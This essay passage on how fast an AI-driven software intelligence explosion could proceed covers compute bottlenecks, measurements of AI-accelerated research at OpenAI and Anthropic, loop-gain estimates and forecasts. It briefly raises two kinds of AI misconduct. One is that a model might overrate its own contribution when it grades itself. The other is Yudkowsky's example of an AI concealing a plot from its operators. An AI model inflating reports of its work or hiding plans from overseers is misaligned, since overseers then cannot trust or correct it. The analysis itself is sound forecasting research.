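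A transition can be late but smooth if the software comes in many small pieces, each of which uses whatever hardware there is. It can also be late but smooth if unused hardware never piles up. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models a world in which investment in compute also drives progress in algorithms. If compute growth slows in that world, algorithmic progress slows too, so AI arrives later but there is no large stock of unused chips when it does. The model assumes that a software-only explosion can't happen, so it isn't evidence that one won't, but it does show that "late but smooth" is a coherent position.

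A transition limited by hardware growth would also be much faster now than it seemed in 2010. Sandberg had in mind the two-year doublings of Moore's law. The stock of AI hardware now grows much faster, partly because companies keep spending more on it. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a developer with enough hardware to run 1,000 copies would have enough for a million in just under six years, compared with 20 years under Moore's law.

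The number of copies may grow faster than the hardware. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold a year, going from 1,000 copies to a million would take four and a half years. But growth in the chip supply has slowed. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Money is probably not the immediate obstacle, at least judging by Anthropic's purchases, the test case that Hutcheson (2026) examined in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*

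A developer can also use extra computing power to make each copy faster or smarter. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold increase in effective compute might correspond to 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast. A large part of the gain would then come from better work by each copy, which multiplying the number of copies by a fixed salary would miss.

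### The compute-bottleneck argument

In the example so far, the copies work for customers. If the copies do AI research instead, they also need chips for experiments, and a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists have a standard formula for this kind of problem, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

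Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here K is the compute available for research, L is the amount of research labour, human or artificial, and Y is the pace of software progress. All three equal 1 today. α is the weight of compute relative to labour, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with K fixed at 1 the pace approaches but never exceeds α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, this ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make progress at most 32 times as fast as today.

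Small changes in ρ make a large difference to the result. With equal weights and fixed compute, the formula gives the following speed-ups.

| ρ | 1,000 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used the formula to argue that a software-only explosion would soon fizzle out. One study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, which equals 1/(1 − ρ), at 0.7. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, so even unlimited research labour would speed up progress by a factor of just under six.

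The hardware ceiling limits the pace of software progress but not the total amount possible. Suppose software efficiency now rises tenfold a year. If about 12 more tenfold increases are possible, as Forethought estimates, they would take 12 years at today's pace. If ideas got no harder to find, they would take four and a half months at 32 times that pace, or about two years at 5.7 times. But ideas do get harder to find, and once extra labour stops helping, nothing offsets the added difficulty, so progress would take longer than these figures suggest.

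*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the growth exponent p for three cases. If labour can easily replace compute, p is 1 + λ − β, as in the model with no bottleneck. If ρ is exactly zero, only labour's share of λ counts. If ρ is negative, λ eventually drops out and leaves 1 − β, which exceeds 1 only if ideas get easier to find. With the earlier values of 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for β, and equal weights, p is 1.1, 0.8 and 0.5 respectively. So fixed compute can prevent an explosion even without a ceiling on the pace, unless the returns to research are high enough to compensate.

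### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), argues that estimates of ρ from the rest of the economy are weak evidence about AI research. The ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold in the settings studied, while an intelligence explosion would increase labour by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also tend to cover short periods. If a factory suddenly doubles its workforce, most of the new workers have nothing to do at first, but managers find uses for them over the years. Studies over longer periods find values of ρ closer to zero. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganize their own work in days or weeks.

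Factory data also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them better. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Better researchers could design more informative experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small tests. Some ways of improving AI, such as better software around an existing model, may not need large experiments.

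Davidson then judges values of ρ by the limit they imply on the pace of progress. If the most pessimistic estimates of ρ were right, trillions of the best possible researchers could only double that pace. Davidson finds any limit below a tenfold increase implausible, and considers a ρ between −0.2 and 0 most likely. He bases this judgement on conversations with AI researchers and on thinking through what such a workforce could do. Someone who thinks that most experiments can't be run with much less compute has no strong reason to share it.

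On this view, compute would barely slow an explosion at first, though it might later. The formula implies that compute limits matter somewhat sooner, since with 1,000 times today's research labour, the pace is already three times higher at a ρ of 0 than at −0.2. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

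### What AI companies' budgets reveal

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure directly how easily AI companies can substitute compute for researchers, and vice versa. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They inferred substitutability from how companies divide their budgets. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that can easily swap the two will buy a lot more compute per researcher, while one that needs them in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix.

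On this measure, labour and compute replace each other easily. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6 percent more compute per employee. Any value above 1 implies that a fixed supply of compute would not put a ceiling on output.

In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of calculations. If researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the largest models, their progress depends on how many such tests the company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in a full training run. This version gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

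The same budgets can support both results because calculations became cheaper while full-size experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much. Over the same period, AI companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute is measured in calculations, they bought far more of it as its price fell, as buyers do when it can replace something else. But the price rose if compute is measured in full-size experiments, and the companies kept paying, as buyers do when nothing can replace what they are buying.

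It is hard to tell from the data which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how companies divide their compute, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate is also uncertain, since it falls from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from sources such as job advertisements. The study is valuable mostly because it identifies the question that matters, which is whether small experiments are good enough.

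Davidson had argued that more efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, as long as the models in those experiments don't have to grow as fast as the largest ones. Over the previous decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of full-size experiments that anyone could run fell. If full-size experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't.

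### Innovations that work only at large scale

That reply assumes that the progress came from research. It may have come partly from larger training runs, because some innovations reduce computing needs more as models grow. A 2026 newsletter essay from Epoch AI gives the example of the change from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In small experiments, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less computing than an LSTM for the same performance in a training run of 10^15 calculations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 calculations and including later innovations gives a total reduction in computing of more than 20,000 times, mostly from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

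If that is typical, some of the progress that seems to come from a steady series of new discoveries is really the growing benefit of a few old ones. That benefit would stop growing if the supply of chips did, so AI researchers with fixed hardware would progress more slowly than the historical record suggests. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* made a similar distinction, and noted that innovations of this kind can fail to improve small models or even make them worse. A laboratory that tests ideas only at small scale might therefore reject the best ones.

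The evidence for the largest savings is limited, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 calculations and the 20,000-fold figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Much of the progress in software also comes from better data, which may depend less on scale. The essay's author now thinks a software-only explosion is less likely than before, but still gives about a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. That is within Davidson's range of 10 to 40 percent, so the two disagree more about the reasons than the odds.

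Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the effect is real but expects it to be small. Its size depends on how AI companies measure their progress. Growth in training runs greatly inflates the result when a company compares its new algorithms with those of a decade ago, but much less when it compares them with last year's. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with three times as much compute as the year before and finds that its algorithms have become about three times as efficient. If it had tested them at the old scale, it would have found them 2.5 times as efficient.

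A correction of that size matters near the threshold for an explosion. Growth rates depend on the logarithm of the improvement, and in the example the correction lowers the estimated growth rate by roughly a fifth. The estimate of r, the returns to research, falls by the same proportion, so an r of 1.2 would drop to about 1. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the measurements at both scales, which would replace the example's invented numbers.

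### Compute for training and compute for research

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. He adds that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that this count includes the later stages of training as well as the first, although a reply points out that the largest models may have used more.

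This makes it harder to credit most recent progress to ever larger training runs. It is also a reason for caution about the number of copies, because Kaplan says public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. If the same is true of the figure for GPT-6 Astra, the estimate of 100,000 to a million copies is too high in the same proportion.

But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can train its final model cheaply after spending a great deal on the experiments that showed how to do it. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means research computing power. Doubling the labour raises the pace by 46 percent, and doubling the compute raises it by 37 percent. Tadepalli argues that a company whose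 researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute. After accounting for these purchases, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, compared with METR's estimate of 80 percent.

The formula also implies that, once AI does all the research, progress is fastest when a developer uses 55 percent of its chips to run AI researchers and 45 percent to run experiments, which leaves none for customers. At the prices in the earlier example, a developer with room for a million copies would then be turning down as much as $200 billion a year in paid work. That would make sense only if the developer expected the faster research to be worth more than that.

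## How fast AI is improving AI, measured and forecast

Software progress can speed itself up only if r, the returns to research, is above 1. Researchers have estimated r from the history of several kinds of software.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought explain the threshold between slowing and accelerating progress with an imaginary AI that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two AIs need three months to write the next six papers, and four AIs then need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows down. If ideas still get harder to find, but each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and infinitely many would take eight months in total.

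Their 2025 report gathers these estimates, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image recognition estimate is the most relevant to modern AI, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate in the bottom row is the least reliable. It is a typical efficiency gain of 28 percent a year divided by the roughly 7 percent yearly growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. Counting the people in a field also misses ideas from outside it. For instance, language models rely on residual connections, a technique that came from image recognition.

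Eth and Davidson then adjust the numbers by judgement. They let r increase by up to a factor of two for improvements made after a model's main training run, and by up to another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. Because all this progress happened while computing power was growing, they lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, which puts the threshold in the middle of the range.

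The reduction could easily be larger. Suppose wages are a third of a developer's research spending, and ρ, which measures how easily labour replaces compute, is zero. Then r falls to a third of its value when compute is fixed. For image recognition, it falls from 1.4 to below 0.5.

### Records from inside AI companies

None of this history includes research done by AI. The main evidence on that comes from AI companies, which have started to publish figures on how they use their own models.

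OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that the ratio doesn't measure discoveries or productivity. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends them finding a better training method.

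Success rates are more informative. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75 percent of the coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

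OpenAI's September figures come from an AI classifier and leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, so the success rate can rise simply because they learn what agents are good at.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September 2026, instead estimates the share of the company's research that AI performs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Its model Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's role on a scale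 from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

By August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, compared with less than 1 percent in February. It was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent and fully autonomous in none. The weakness of these figures is that Claude itself judged how much it contributed. A constant bias would affect the trend less than the level, but a new version of the model might also rate its contribution more generously.

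### Why more output need not mean faster progress

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours: 50 of coding, 20 of deciding what to do and 30 of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project still takes about 56 hours, so research is only 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR notes that if research needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, faster coding alone couldn't raise code output that much. If half the time went to other work, output could at most double. So engineers must be using code for things they previously did without, and those extra uses are probably worth less than the code they would have written anyway. A commenter on Kwa's post describes testing more product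 ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

A better measure would be how fast the finished models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, a figure Tadepalli disputes.

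Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the result. But the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with other choices in the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the 80 percent figure.

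Anthropic seems unsure how much AI has sped up AI development. In August it published a document describing the increase as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document gave a central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher.

### Surveys and controlled studies

Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's researchers put the figure at about four. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier survey that Anthropic used in a risk report, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

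METR distrusts such answers partly because of a randomised trial. In 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues randomly chose the tasks on which experienced open-source developers could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them faster. That result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already presents newer data as evidence on how AI accelerates developers. Such trials are getting harder to run because they need people willing to do half their work without AI.

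Other studies compare AI with people directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic test of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. Recent models also tend to beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimization problem, but they fail most complex debugging problems. Results like these are hard to turn into a single estimate of how much AI speeds up research as a whole.

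### The loop gain

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and eight co-authors try to combine the evidence. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers, the stock of chips and all other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Their answer uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1 percent. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

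(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1.

The product on the left is the loop gain. Each gain in algorithms leads to further gains through more capable models and more research effort, and the loop gain, like Burtsev's reproduction number, is the size of those further gains relative to the first. The return to research is the same r as before. When AI does all the research and its effort rises in proportion to efficiency, the other two terms multiply to 1, so the condition reduces to the familiar r > 1.

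| Term | Value | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | Algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and so do staff and experimental compute | Estimates of efficiency growth run from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, and spending shares are unknown |
| Research effort per unit of capability | Unknown | No study measures it directly | Studies of productivity rarely report how much more capable the AI was |
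| Capability per unit of efficiency | 6.5 | The slope of ECI scores against training compute | Assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale |

The 6.5 means that improving efficiency by a factor of e, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 points to a model's ECI score. Since the return to research is 1, the missing term, which is the gain in research productivity from each extra ECI point, has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

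Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the loop gain from progress since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding agent Claude Code. At that time AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff now report working four times as fast. That is a compound increase of about 9 percent per point, which gives a loop gain of about 0.56.

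The authors think the fourfold figure is probably too high. If the true speed-up is twofold, each point is worth about 4 percent. The calculation also assumes that research speeds up as much as staff do. If wages are a third of research spending and ρ is again zero, staff who work four times as fast make research only 1.6 times as fast, and each point is worth 3 percent.

However, 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and the authors expect recent points to have been worth more than early ones. Research productivity would have to double within about four and a half points to meet the threshold. Even crude measurements would quickly show several such doublings.

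The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. In one of the published figures the paper lists, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of threefold raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. If efficiency grows only 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to 18 percent. Research input is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year as a result, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

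Another calculation also suggests that the loop is still too weak. Older estimates suggest that one extra ECI point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the AI. The effect on research is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Even at 30 percent, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. Nobody has published the share, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with wages and experiments.

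AI could more than double the pace of software progress even with a loop gain below 1, the threshold at which progress becomes self-sustaining. If growth in staff and chips would by itself produce one unit of progress, a gain of 0.56 adds 0.56 units, which add another 0.31, and so on to a total of about 2.3. METR's finding at Anthropic therefore does not show that the company has crossed the threshold.

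Crossing it would not guarantee a long explosion either, because the elasticities can change. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step free would double overall efficiency, and then the rapid growth would end. Some steps also have little room to improve. For example, software that already uses 50 percent of its chips' capacity can at most double that share.

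The 15 percent threshold doesn't account for the revenue that more capable models bring in, which buys chips and data that make the next models more capable. Adding these feedback loops to the paper's model makes acceleration easier, but it requires five more elasticities, and the paper leaves that estimate for later work.

### Narrow and broad capability

AI progress could also accelerate without helping customers much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI find better algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability has to feed back into research, so the loop gain can exceed 1 while broad capability barely improves.

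AI is unusually well suited to finding better algorithms because a computer can check whether a new training method reaches the same score with less computing. Much of the work in the wider economy can't be checked as quickly. An AI that manages a hospital ward or negotiates a contract may need experience that better algorithms cannot supply.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI doubles the efficiency of its algorithms ten times in a year. The first doubling raises broad capability by 10 percent, the second by 5 percent, the third by 2.5 percent, and so on. Algorithms end the year about a thousand times as efficient, but broad capability is only about 21 percent higher, and no number of further doublings would add much. If economic output is proportional to broad capability, the developer's product is only about 21 percent better, even though the developer has started an intelligence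 explosion. The developer would also save a great deal on training, though its customers might care little about that.

The authors consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they say they deliberately draw the distinction too sharply. A narrow system trying to improve benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost everything. *What Improves, Who Drives It* warns that more capable agents are not necessarily better at producing further improvements, so even rapid progress in narrow tasks doesn't show that the self-improvement loop has closed.

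The economic evidence so far is mixed. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

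Some of that acceleration comes from combining two companies with different growth rates. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, total growth moves towards tenfold even if neither company's growth speeds up. Revenue is still a useful check on benchmarks, because customers have little reason to pay for narrow capability that doesn't help with their work.

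### Turning r into years of progress

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden imagine that AI has taken over all AI research. They replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold chips fixed and assume nobody pauses the work to check it for safety.

Their simulation draws its three main inputs at random from these ranges:

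| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 | Surveys of researchers, lists of possible gains and a simple economic model |
| r, adjusted for fixed compute | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Past data, with adjustments for compute limits and smarter AIs |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 tenfold increases | A comparison with human learning, plus guesses about what lies beyond it |

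Each time software doubles, the model computes how long the next doubling will take. This time gets shorter while r is above 1. But r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling, so every explosion eventually slows down.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that AI makes more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it makes more than ten. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace, with growth in both compute and software. They assume that software supplied half of that progress. With no new chips, all progress must come from software, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvement.

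The range for the initial speed-up almost produces these results by itself. If the pace never changed after the initial jump, software would have to improve at least six times as fast as before to make three years of progress in one year, and at least twenty times as fast to make ten. The model gives each doubling between 2 and 32 equal probability, which implies a 60 percent chance of a speed-up of at least six times and a 17 percent chance of at least twenty. The full simulation gives 57 and 18 percent. The other inputs matter in individual runs, but their effects roughly cancel out on average.

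That makes the initial speed-up very important, but the evidence for it is thin. Five researchers estimated how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress overall, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. When they estimated separate sources of speed-up one by one, the total was almost three times as high. The distance to the ceiling is even less certain. The paper calls that estimate partly guesswork and says its exact figures are "obviously not to be trusted".

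They are more confident about the rough size of the effect. They think AI progress could easily be three times as fast for a year, and possibly ten times, but thirty times would need a major change in how AI works. That conclusion assumes AI can already do all AI research, so the 60 percent is not the chance of an explosion by any particular date.

### What forecasters expect

In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave 8 percent. Both estimates look low given the near-doubling that METR later found at Anthropic, although that finding concerns one company's benchmark scores.

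More recent forecasts are bolder. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's assessment to suggest that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes recent trends will continue through the parts of research where agents still fail, such as OpenAI's inference code.

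Researchers also disagree about how far an explosion would go. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden expect at least several tenfold improvements in algorithms. They compare this with the view of Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025), who doubt that an explosion in software alone would last beyond one. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Erdil and Barnett's limit amounts to roughly one year of recent progress. A developer who agreed with them would see much less value in being the first to automate research.

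At the other extreme, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats it as plausible that AI could jump from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks. Kokotajlo and Lifland's (2025) forecast for *AI 2027*, an intelligence explosion scenario, is towards the fast end of Davidson and Houlden's range, since their model gives about a 20 percent chance of anything faster than the forecast's median.

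Mowshowitz judges that the speed-up METR found is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. That is a reason to take the scenario's dates seriously, but only weak evidence about r, because people and money, rather than AI itself, can keep progress ahead of schedule for years.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that would replace the guesses. The most direct experiment would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. That is expensive, but a company could reduce the cost by using AI labour in place of people. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still.

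They also want a randomised trial of extra capability, in which a company could give some of its researchers the newest model and the rest an older one. If the models were one ECI point apart, the trial would have to detect a 15 percent difference in research productivity, which random variation could easily hide. With models four or five points apart, it would only have to detect a doubling.

Researchers could also train old algorithms on new data, and new algorithms on old data, to measure how much of the progress in software comes from better data. Repeating efficiency measurements at several scales would test the assumption behind the 6.5 figure.

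AI companies already have some of the missing numbers and could publish them without running new experiments. They are how much of the companies' research budget goes to staff, experiments and running AI, how fast spending on each is growing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

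## What a lead over rivals is worth

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always 1.41 times as capable as the follower, because three months is half the doubling time.

If growth instead follows the power law with p = 2, the leader's capability is proportional to 1/s, where s is the number of months it has left before the model's singularity. The follower has s + 3 months left, so the leader is (s + 3)/s times as capable.

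| Months to the leader's singularity | Ratio if capability doubles every six months | Ratio if p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.41 | 1.125 |
| 12 | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 4 |
| 0.25 (about a week) | 1.41 | 13 |

Two years before the singularity, the lead looks less important than it would under ordinary exponential growth, so today's gap between two developers is a poor guide to what the same lead will be worth later. If p is below 1, the gap shrinks over time. In the earlier example with p = 0.9, a three-month lead makes the leader 11 percent more capable after five years but only 6 percent after twenty.

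A minimum generation time (the shortest time one round of improvement can take) keeps the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's finite, because only so many rounds fit into a three-month lead. If each round adds 10 percent and takes at least a week, the leader can be at most 13 rounds ahead, or about 3.5 times as capable. If each round takes at least three months, the leader can be at most one round ahead, or 10 percent more capable.

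A ceiling on capability eventually closes the gap. The follower reaches the ceiling three months after the leader, and the ratio of their capabilities returns to 1. A lead then has lasting value only if the leader uses the time to gain something that the follower can't take back.

### When a small gap matters

An AI that is twice as capable as its rivals does not necessarily bring twice the profit or power. In a 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he expected a slightly worse AI to exist before any incredibly intelligent one, and to change the world almost as much. If so, the incredibly intelligent AI would add only a little to what its predecessor was already doing.

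Yudkowsky accepted that there would be a predecessor, but not that it would have nearly the same impact. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain technology of humans but far less than 10 percent of the effect on their environment. Some abilities are also useful only when complete. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of a plot from its operators would have good reason not to attempt it, while one that could hide all of it might.

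Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution had not been selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers do, so the usefulness of AI should rise more smoothly. The AI market has mostly fit this prediction so far, since companies whose models are slightly behind the best still find plenty of customers. But that is evidence about ordinary paid work, and Yudkowsky's examples concern abilities that nobody would sell. A three-month lead could be worth little in ordinary paid work but almost everything if it gave a developer one of those abilities first.

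### Could one small team outgrow everyone else?

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated a broader version of the question on a blog in 2008. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors building on each other's work for decades, and Yudkowsky expected an extremely fast one.

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good at improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

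The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, then led a skilled team that did so. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of the century years before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that visiting the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

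Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools lacked "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Human brains had it, and Yudkowsky thought this was why humans took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson was not sure what the word meant, and saw no reason why AIs would build on their early wins more than human toolmakers do.

They agreed on much of what makes a lead larger or smaller. The best competitor gets further ahead when early wins make later ones easier, success depends on a few crucial choices, or the first to arrive can easily seize something valuable. Its lead stays smaller when information leaks, everyone uses the same standards, or companies depend on each other for parts. Hanson noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while the winners from farming and industry had much smaller leads. Hanson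 thought this was mainly because information had come to leak much more easily.

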